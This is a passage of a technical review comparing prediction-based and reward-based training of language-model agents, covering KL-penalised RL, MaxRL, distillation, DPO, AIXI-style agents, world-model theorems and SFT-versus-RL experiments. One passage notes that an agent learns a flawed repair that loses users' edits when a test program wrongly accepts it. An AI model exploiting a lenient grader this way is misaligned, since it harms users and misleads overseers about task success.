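With a KL penalty, the match concerns the end of training and not the single step. The best policy is then proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence, and the best policy $p^*$ is the posterior. The proof rewrites the objective as

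$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \beta D(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D(p \,\|\, p^*), \qquad Z = \sum_i p_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

The policy doesn't affect $\beta \log Z$, and the last term is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$. For the three commands, with a reward of 1 for the second, this gives:

| | Command 1 | Command 2 | Command 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (reference model) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
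| Posterior at $\beta = 1$ | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Posterior at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

Success counts as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$. The first and third commands earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 7:1. If the second and third commands both worked, their ratio would likewise stay at 2:1, whereas reward training without a penalty widened it to 14:1.

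We can also reach the same posterior with the prediction loss if we sample from the reference model, keep every success, keep each failure with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$ (37% at $\beta = 1$, 14% at $\beta = 0.5$), and train on the remaining samples. The commands then occur in the training text in exactly the same proportions as in the posterior. This training minimises the forward KL to $p^*$, but the optimum is still $p^*$ if the model is flexible enough to match it.

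Korbak and colleagues go further, arguing that the benefit comes from minimising a divergence and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that reward without the penalty makes a model collapse onto a few outputs, while a method that minimises a divergence without reinforcement learning works about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. Their conclusion was reasonable in 2022, when rewards mostly represented human taste in text. It fits less well for agents rewarded by a test program, since many recent recipes drop the penalty and still improve the model.

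Even with a penalty, a real run may stop far from the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that training approaches the Bayesian result as it converges, and that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the KL divergence reaches a chosen threshold.

For an agent to match the posterior exactly, the environment must also always give the same reply to the same actions. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole trajectories, which include the environment's replies. Suppose a download fails at random half the time and the task needs the file. The posterior gives more weight to rollouts in which the download worked, but no policy can make the server more reliable, so the agent can't match the posterior exactly.

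### Maximising the log of the success rate

A model's success rate $p$ on a task is a probability. Ordinary reward training maximises $p$, but one could instead maximise $\log p$, as prediction training does for the probability of a token. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls methods with this aim MaxRL. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, the change divides each task's gradient by its success rate.

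Ordinary reward training turns out to be the first term of a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla \log p = \big[1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots\big]\, \nabla p.$$

The left-hand series is the standard expansion of the logarithm around $p = 1$, and $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, or 1 minus pass@k. The bracket on the right is a geometric series that adds up to $1/p$. Keeping only the 1 gives the usual policy gradient, which maximises pass@1, and each further term adds a share of the gradient of pass@2, pass@3 and so on. Because the expansion is around $p = 1$, the first term is a good approximation on tasks that the model nearly always solves and a poor one on hard tasks. Keeping $T$ terms gives a weight of $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$. Together with the weight that Tajwar and colleagues derive for GRPO, this gives:

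| Success rate | Ordinary reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 8 terms | MaxRL, 128 terms | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 72.4 | 100 |
| 20% | 1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation already favours hard tasks, but it favours nearly solved ones just as much.

The method is a small change to the code. The gradient of $\log p$ equals the average gradient over successful rollouts, so the trainer sums the gradients from those rollouts and divides by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. With $N$ attempts, this estimates the first $N$ terms without bias. The researchers also use a baseline in practice, which reduces the number of terms by one. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's average, divided by that average. For the git task with one success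 in eight, the success gets +7 and each failure −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. A group of eight failures still provides no learning signal.

In the three-command example, dividing the reward update by 0.2 gives (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1), the same update as from a demonstration. When a task has exactly one right answer and the model gives it directly, maximising the log of the success rate is the same as minimising the prediction loss on that answer. When several answers are right, the two can still differ, because MaxRL scales the update for each task without changing how it divides probability among the correct answers. The correct answer that the model already finds most likely therefore still gains more than the others.

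Tajwar and colleagues first tested the theory on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where they could compare reward training with training on the prediction loss, cross-entropy. The model received a reward of 1 for naming the right category. Ordinary reward training made no real progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, while MaxRL performed nearly as well as cross-entropy training once it had enough guesses.

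The other experiments have no such yardstick, so they compare MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a plain policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts. On mazes, using a tiny model, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, which the model saw up to 50 times, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly, but overtook them after about 30 passes and kept more of its pass@k. On four harder mathematics sets, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at a single attempt. At large $k$, it improved on both GRPO and the starting model in seven of eight comparisons. It also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to solve the same share of problems.

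These results make a good case for the weighting on tasks with a single final answer. Tajwar and colleagues list several-turn tasks, graded rewards and off-policy training as future work, so the evidence doesn't yet reach agents in a terminal. (A successor, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats the right-or-wrong reward as a special case.)

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. Ordinarily, the teacher generates texts and the student learns to predict them, which is SFT. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the texts and is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. The student learns from its own samples, as in reward training, but each token has its own target, as in prediction.

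The usual loss is the reverse KL from student to teacher, summed over the positions of the student's text. Its gradient is a policy gradient in which each token has the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives the three commands probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the student tries the first command, that token gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95. The second command would get +1.39 and the third 0. The advantages shrink towards zero as the student approaches the teacher, so training settles on the teacher's probabilities. The student can learn this way even if none of its attempts succeed. KL-penalised reward training is also on-policy distillation, but its teacher is the posterior $p^*$, which exists only as a formula.

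The per-token loss differs slightly from the KL divergence between whole texts because it ignores how an early token changes the contexts that follow. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) tried a gradient that includes this effect and found no measurable gain.

A student model that learns from its own samples can outperform its teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), teacher and student were copies of the same small model, FLAN-T5 Large, but only the teacher had trained on a set of school mathematics problems. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems and the student 14.4%. After distillation, the student scored higher than the teacher, and training on the student's own texts worked better than training on fixed ones.

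A developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. SDPO, a method from Hübotter and colleagues, uses the model as its own teacher. The model attempts a problem and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message. The same model then processes its attempt again with the feedback in its prompt, or with a successful attempt at the same problem if the group contains one. It generates no new text in this step, and the trainer only records how the probability of each token has changed. In one example, the task was to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The probabilities changed in the part of the code that sets the end of the range, and the rest of the answer kept an advantage near zero. GRPO would have given every token of a failed answer the same negative weight.

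Standard agent training masks the error message out of the loss, while next-observation prediction trains the model to predict it. SDPO instead uses it as context for judging the actions that came before it.

On 131 competition programming problems, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged into a single number per attempt, so the content of the feedback helps even without a separate weight for each token. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers written by the self-teacher gave 42.7%. The teacher had the same information as in SDPO, which suggests that much of the remaining difference comes from having the student write the text.

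SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret its own errors, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also needs a teacher that changes slowly. Training eventually diverged when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. SDPO's advantages are biased, unlike GRPO's, because they follow the model's assessment of its mistakes rather than the reward itself.

### Why reward training can still win

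If the losses are equivalent under the right conditions, the extra step of using a reward needs a justification. Swamy and colleagues looked for one in training on human preferences, where people mark the better of two texts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on these pairs. The two-stage method first trains a reward model to predict the preferences, then trains the policy on its own samples, which the reward model scores.

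Both routes provably end at the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences. The reward model is trained only on the preference pairs, so it can't add information. Yet on a summarisation task, with the same data, starting model and optimiser, the route that trains a reward model first won 10 to 12 percentage points more of its comparisons, as judged by GPT-4o.

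The researchers tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the longer route made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the search easier. Restricting the preference data to one narrow source did not remove the advantage either. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A few thousand pairs may be enough to learn a simple judge but too few to learn how to write every sentence. Training against the judge then limits the search to policies that are best for some simple judge, while DPO searches among all policies.

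If this account is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues cut the summaries to two words, and the longer route's lead fell to about 1 point. They also replaced the preferences with a score for word overlap with a human summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary, and the lead disappeared. Both results fit the prediction, though each change also altered the task in other ways. The account also implies that the gap should close with enough data, but it did not narrow over the range they tried.

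An agent's test program gives reward training a further advantage that the theorem leaves out. The program wasn't trained on the demonstrations, so its scores can add information that the demonstrations lack. The classic argument for on-policy training is that a model learns to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues set this argument aside because a model that only appends text to a summary can't take anything back. A terminal agent can undo a mistake, as in the git transcript. The researchers expect the gap to be larger for agents but did not test any.

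### Who writes and who scores

Software for training agents now treats the losses as interchangeable parts. In Prime Intellect's *prime-rl gets an Algorithms layer*, from July 2026, an algorithm consists of three choices: which model writes the rollouts, how each token gets its weight, and which of three losses uses the weight (policy gradient, cross-entropy or reverse KL). The trainer can then mix samples from different algorithms in one batch. Set out in this way, the methods differ as follows:

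| Method | Who writes the tokens | Who or what scores them | Weight on a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | Nobody | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | An earlier version of the model | Test program | 1 or 0 |
| GRPO and MaxRL | The current model | Test program | One number per rollout |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | Another model | A separate number |
| Self-distillation | The current model | The same model, with feedback | A separate number |

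A developer can use the identities to convert one weight into another, but not to supply text that nobody wrote, such as a recovery from an error that no demonstrator made, or to correct a wrong score. If the test program accepts a repair that loses half the user's edits, the agent learns to make that repair under any of the reward formulas. An agent trained with MaxRL would learn it faster at first, because MaxRL gives rare successes the most weight.

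## Theory: why a predictor that acts must treat its own actions differently

A model that predicts whole transcripts also predicts the commands in them, so it can act if a program samples the next command from it and runs it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a policy, a forecast of what an action will cause, and a guess at which action caused a known change as parts of one joint distribution over actions and observations. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that learning this distribution from records of experts and letting the policy part act goes wrong when the experts knew something that the records leave out.

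### Two doors

A prize is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. An expert who knows where it is always opens the correct door. A model learns to predict the expert's choices and their results from records that don't show what the expert knew. The best predictions it can make, and does make, are a probability of 0.5 that the expert will open each door and, once the expert has opened one, a probability of 1 that the prize is behind it.

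Now the model has to choose a door itself. It samples "left", and the word enters its context just as the expert's choice would have. The chosen door had the prize behind it in every record, so the model again assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being behind the left door, although the true probability is still 0.5.

Suppose that a clue, correct 80% of the time, then points to the right door. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the chosen door and $o$ the clue. If the model reads its own choice as the expert's, Bayes' rule gives (up to a scaling that makes the two doors' probabilities add up to 1)

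$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

If it treats the choice as its own intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$, the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta).$$

| | Prize on the left | Prize on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything happens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the expert opens the left door | 1 | 0 |
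| Chance that the clue points right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Result if the action counts as evidence | 1 | 0 |
| Result if the action counts as an intervention | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the first calculation, the zero cancels the clue's effect, and further clues would not help. If the expert were right only 95% of the time, the error would be smaller, but the model would still assign 83% probability to the left door. The example adapts a problem by Ortega and colleagues that has two boxes, a prize and a frog, but no clue.

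Ortega and colleagues ran a noisier version with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's multiplies the odds that the machine it just played is the best one by 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3, so they still double after a loss. In three runs of 20 plays, this model settled on a wrong machine twice, and in one of those runs it played the same poor machine 19 times for five payouts. A model that treated its plays as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

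The same thing can happen in a terminal. Suppose that every demonstrator who typed `git cherry-pick 650dba4` already knew which commit held the lost edits. A model trained on those records could sample a commit hash at random and then write as though that commit held them. This error matters when later observations are sparse or ambiguous. If the model next runs `git show 650dba4`, the terminal prints the changes, and what the model inferred from its own action hardly matters. Ortega and colleagues accept that in many domains the observations are informative enough to make the error negligible.

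### Learning to intervene

The proposed remedy is to sample each new action from $P(a_{t+1} \mid \text{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})$, which treats past observations as evidence and past actions as interventions. The agent samples a guess about $\theta$ based on what it has observed, then does what an expert would do if that guess were correct. This is Thompson sampling, an established method for balancing trying things out against using what is already known.

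A neural network trained on transcripts supplies only ordinary conditional probabilities, which are not enough to calculate the intervention. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training. The agent acts, its action stays in the context, and an expert who knows $\theta$ then reveals what they would have done instead. The agent learns from the prediction loss on the expert's action, not on its own. They call this counterfactual teaching. It resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations the learner reaches. However, DAgger deals with unfamiliar situations, a problem that shrinks as the learner gets better at imitation, while the two-door error remains however much data the model has.

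The scheme needs an expert on call. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because once the agent chooses differently from the record, the rest of the record no longer applies. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

The ordinary prediction loss is enough for learning to predict observations, provided that the agent took the actions itself. On the expert's records, the loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being behind whichever door the expert opened. On the agent's own attempts, the prize turns up half the time, so the loss is lowest at 0.5, which is the correct probability for an agent that doesn't know where the prize is. This is an argument for training next-observation prediction on the agent's own rollouts, even when demonstrations are plentiful.

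Reward can also correct the error. If the agent may change doors after the clue, staying with the left door earns 0.2 on average and switching earns 0.8, so policy-gradient training makes switching more likely. But a model that assigns the left door a probability near 1 will rarely switch, so it will rarely earn the reward for switching.

### AIXI: predict the world, search for the action

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that avoids the problem by not predicting its own actions at all. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as a generalisation of optimal passive prediction to active agents. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and weights each by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Its forecast of the next percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation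 and a reward, is the weighted average

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history so far, $\nu$ an environment and $w$ its current weight. After each percept, AIXI multiplies the weight of every environment by $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)/\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$. This update has no factor for the probability of the action, so AIXI automatically uses the second of the two formulas above. Ortega and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does the same, since it treats an action as an input to the environment and not as a random event to explain.

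AIXI then searches through the possible sequences of actions and percepts, adds up the predicted rewards, and takes the first step of the best plan. In the two-door problem, it would compare an expected reward of 0.2 for the left door with 0.8 for the right. AIXI therefore predicts reward as it does any other observation, and also tries to maximise it. It uses past rewards only to improve the forecasts its search relies on, whereas a policy gradient update directly makes rewarded actions more likely.

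No computer can run AIXI, because the list of environments is infinite. Even an approximation repeats a compute-intensive search at every step, whereas a language model can sample from its policy. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of the theory, briefly mentions another design, which would treat the agent's actions as random variables too and then condition on them.

### Agents that predict themselves

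Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of the search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's forecast $\xi$ of the environment and adds a second weighted average, $\zeta$, over policies that might describe its own behaviour. At each step it estimates how much reward would follow each action if it behaved as $\zeta$ predicts from then on, and takes the best:

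$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a).$$

By the agent's own estimate, the chosen action is at least as good as what $\zeta$ would have done on average. The action is added to the history, $\zeta$ learns to predict it, and the next estimates are based on slightly better behaviour. The improvement comes from picking the highest-valued action, since training $\zeta$ on its own unfiltered samples would not improve it. MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games, similarly trains its policy to predict the results of its own search.

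Self-AIXI updates its weights on environments only from percepts and its weights on policies only from actions. When the agent chooses the left door, it therefore learns something about its own habits but nothing about the prize.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, but the proof assumes a condition that they only conjecture holds. It also requires $\zeta$ to include the agent's own policy among those it considers. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls assumptions in the proof unjustified and proposes a version that sometimes acts at random and is provably close to optimal in the long run. In Catt and colleagues' small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

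Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and remove the separation. Their agent has a single set of hypotheses, which they call universes. Each universe $\lambda$ describes the environment and the agent together, and the agent updates its weights on its own actions as well as on its percepts:

$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}\, a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})\, \frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})},$$

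where $\rho$ is the weighted average over universes. The numerator is the factor that Ortega and colleagues remove. Meulemans and colleagues know the alternative and reject it for two reasons. Current language models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions, so conditioning describes them better. Conditioning also opens a path to cooperation between similar agents.

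The second reason depends on cases such as a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds its forecast of the copy fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, the agent expects $1 + 4p$ from defecting and $3p$ from cooperating, so the agent defects, and so does the copy. An agent that conditions on its choice expects the copy to do the same, compares 3 with 1, and cooperates. Here the agent's action is evidence of what the copy will do, because the same decision procedure produces both choices. Philosophers call these two ways of reasoning causal and evidential decision theory, and they still disagree about which is right.

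The disagreement over the two-door problem is smaller than it looks. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's forecasts converge to the truth if the agent initially gives some probability to the true universe, with itself in it. Over many rounds with new doors, such an agent would learn that the prize is behind its chosen door half the time. The error in the original example came from hypotheses based on someone else's actions. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and only for actions the agent takes, not those it considers and rejects.

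Its starting condition is also hard to meet. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies joint AIXI, which uses one universal predictor for both actions and percepts. AIXI's planning is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its list, so the list doesn't contain the agent itself and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle, and with a new universal predictor. Both are existence proofs rather than designs for a working agent.

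### When reward alone produces a world model

All these agents are designed to forecast their environment. Agents trained only on reward are not, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable one must learn to do so.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps in order, including choices of the form "achieve this sequence or that one". For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Its policy is deterministic. Then anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with

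$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a download succeeds 30% of the time. The agent must either start with command A and then get at most $k$ successes in 100 downloads, or start with command B and then get more than $k$. The second option is easier at $k = 20$, and the first is easier at $k = 40$. The agent's opening command shows which option it is pursuing. It will switch options at a value of $k$ near 30, so the experimenter can estimate the success probability without asking the agent for a prediction. For a 30% transition and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps.

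So an agent can acquire a world model without a prediction loss. If reward training produces an agent that handles long and varied goals well, its policy contains a world model. Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free path leads to general agents. That is a fair claim about what such an agent must know, but it doesn't establish that a developer should train the world model explicitly, because the theorem doesn't cover how quickly either kind of training produces such an agent.

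For agents in a terminal, the theorem applies only if their goals have more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an optimal agent with only next-step goals gives no information about the probabilities. An agent that learned one narrow family of tasks may fall outside the theorem too. "Contains" means that an algorithm can recover the probabilities from the policy's choices. It doesn't imply that the model can write out what the terminal will print. The theorem is therefore consistent with the finding of Shrivastava and colleagues that reward training alone raised task success but barely changed the prediction of terminal output.

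Language models sample their actions and see only part of the machine's state, which violates two of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases. A randomising agent can split its probability between the two bets when they are about equally good, but it must put more than half on the better one when they differ enough. The estimate is less precise, and for randomising agents the proof needs $\delta$ below one half.

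The assumption that the agent is competent at every goal is harder to relax. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is even slightly short of optimal, then for any allowed failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. They replace the global guarantee with a local one. If the agent does well on goals that depend on one particular transition, such as logging in to a website, its implicit estimate of that transition's probability must be accurate, though its other estimates may be badly wrong. Their procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so it cannot be used to discover a probability that is not already known. An experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that requiring competence at every goal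 is stricter than necessary. In a random environment with 20 states, their agents failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered probabilities had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a related theorem by Richens and Everitt that agents must have learned a causal model if they keep performing well when someone intervenes on the environment. Richens and colleagues show that performing well under such interventions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment, since it may be impossible to tell from the transition probabilities alone which of two variables influences the other.

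### Understanding, goals and a single objective

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known case for prediction in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shrivastava and colleagues quote him as saying that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The two-door example supports this for text that others wrote. To predict what the expert finds, the model has to infer from the expert's choice where the prize is. The same inference is a mistake when the model generated the choice itself, because it did so without knowing where the prize was.

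Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that text prediction has no goal and no consequences. He is right about fixed text, since the next word of a book is the same whatever the model predicts. In an agent's rollouts, actions do have consequences, because different commands produce different terminal output, which shows whether a forecast was correct. Prediction still has no goal there, because predicting an error message well lowers the loss as much as predicting a success message equally well. The loss alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the command that works.

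Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, derives perception and action from one objective, which is to reduce the mismatch between an organism's predictions and its sensations. The organism can change its predictions, which is perception, or change the world, which is action. Someone who expects to feel warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat.

The standard objection is that the most predictable place is a dark, quiet room, so an agent that only minimised surprise would go there and stay. A terminal agent of this kind could keep running `true`, a command that prints nothing. *Math for AI safety* gives the two usual answers, a goal distribution and a term for information. In a common form of the theory, the agent picks the action $a$ with the lowest expected free energy:

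$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \tilde p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,q(s \mid a)\big)\big].$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the goal distribution, which gives high probability to the observations the agent should bring about, and $q$ is the agent's belief about the hidden state $s$. The second term favours actions likely to change that belief. In the two-door problem, looking at the clue before choosing is worth 0.28 bits, while the dark room is worth nothing.

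These additions answer the objection, but the first reintroduces reward. If $\tilde p(o)$ is proportional to $e^{r(o)}$, minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise recasts AIXI's planning as minimising expected free energy, so the two theories are more similar than their terminology suggests. The goal distribution must also come from a source other than the agent's record of what usually happens, because otherwise the first term would favour whatever the agent had seen most often, including error messages.

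## Experiments that train the same model by prediction or by reward

Researchers can compare the two losses directly by training one copy of a model on demonstrations and another on reward, then testing both. Most such experiments change both the weight on each token and the source of the text, but a few hold one of these fixed. In those few, researchers mostly trace differences in generalisation and forgetting to the source of the text.

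### Tasks with changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known comparison, which used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images. In one task, the model had to write an equation that combined the numbers on four cards to make 24. In the other, it followed walking directions through city streets. The researchers first trained the model with SFT so that its answers had a usable format, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using equal amounts of computation.

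During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and the model moved by compass directions such as "north". In the test, the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the moves were "left" and "right". The prompt stated the rules each time.

| Test with changed rules | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
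| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the share of correct steps, and the card figures are the share of games solved. Changing the pictures gave the same pattern. Training on routes in New York with PPO raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

PPO's gains depended on conditions that the paper's title leaves out. The model could revise an answer after a checking program commented on it. In the text card game, PPO improved the score under changed rules by 6.0 points when the model had ten tries, but by only 0.5 points when it had one. PPO also failed in every run that skipped the initial SFT, and it could not rescue a checkpoint that had gone through too much SFT.

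The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% could mean that the model had lost the skill or that it had learned to ignore the instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested the second explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B learned the correct next move in 3,981 positions, always written as "Up", "Down", "Left" or "Right". It then solved 98% of similar puzzles, but none when the prompt asked for the moves as numbers from 1 to 4.

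The researchers then built a fake test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. The model scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles, but it answered in the old words whatever the prompt asked for. The list of moves had been identical in every training example, so the model could reach a low loss without using it.

The remedy was to name the four moves with random words in each training example and explain them in the prompt. This fixed the renamed moves but not the harder puzzles, for which the model also needed demonstrations with written reasoning:

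| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Similar puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

So the prediction loss doesn't force a model to memorise one set of rules. The experiment is less convincing as a comparison of the losses. The reasoning came from a copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had first trained by reward on the same tasks, so reward had already shaped the demonstrations. The GRPO baseline was also weak. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved only 43% of puzzles like those in training.

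*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) still attributes memorisation to the SFT objective. Its evidence is that the SFT models in Chu and colleagues' study memorised even when the demonstrations contained errors. But adding errors to the answers doesn't vary the instructions, so this evidence doesn't rule out Lin and colleagues' explanation.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a more realistic setting. Models trained by reward on mathematics also improved in other areas, while models fine-tuned on mathematical solutions often got worse outside reasoning tasks.

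Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer and then kept training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems, each with a long, checked solution from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but little better elsewhere, and followed instructions less well. Scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting level. After eight passes, the score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

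The quality of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. The programming score fell to 20.4% with NuminaMath, a collection of lower-quality solutions, and rose to 43.8% with worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game. This suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carry over better than mathematical content. Smaller models gained less from the same data and tended to copy the length of the solutions. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues did not train any models by reward, so their results show that SFT can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reward training.

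Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made the closest comparison. They pointed out that GRPO with eight rollouts per problem learns from eight times as many answers as SFT with one demonstration per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, gave SFT the same number of answers as GRPO, and averaged the results of twelve tests in other areas:

| Training | Answers used in SFT | Average on other tests |
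|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| GRPO | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, answers by Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, answers by the GRPO-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, answers by Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, answers by the GRPO-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 44.4 |

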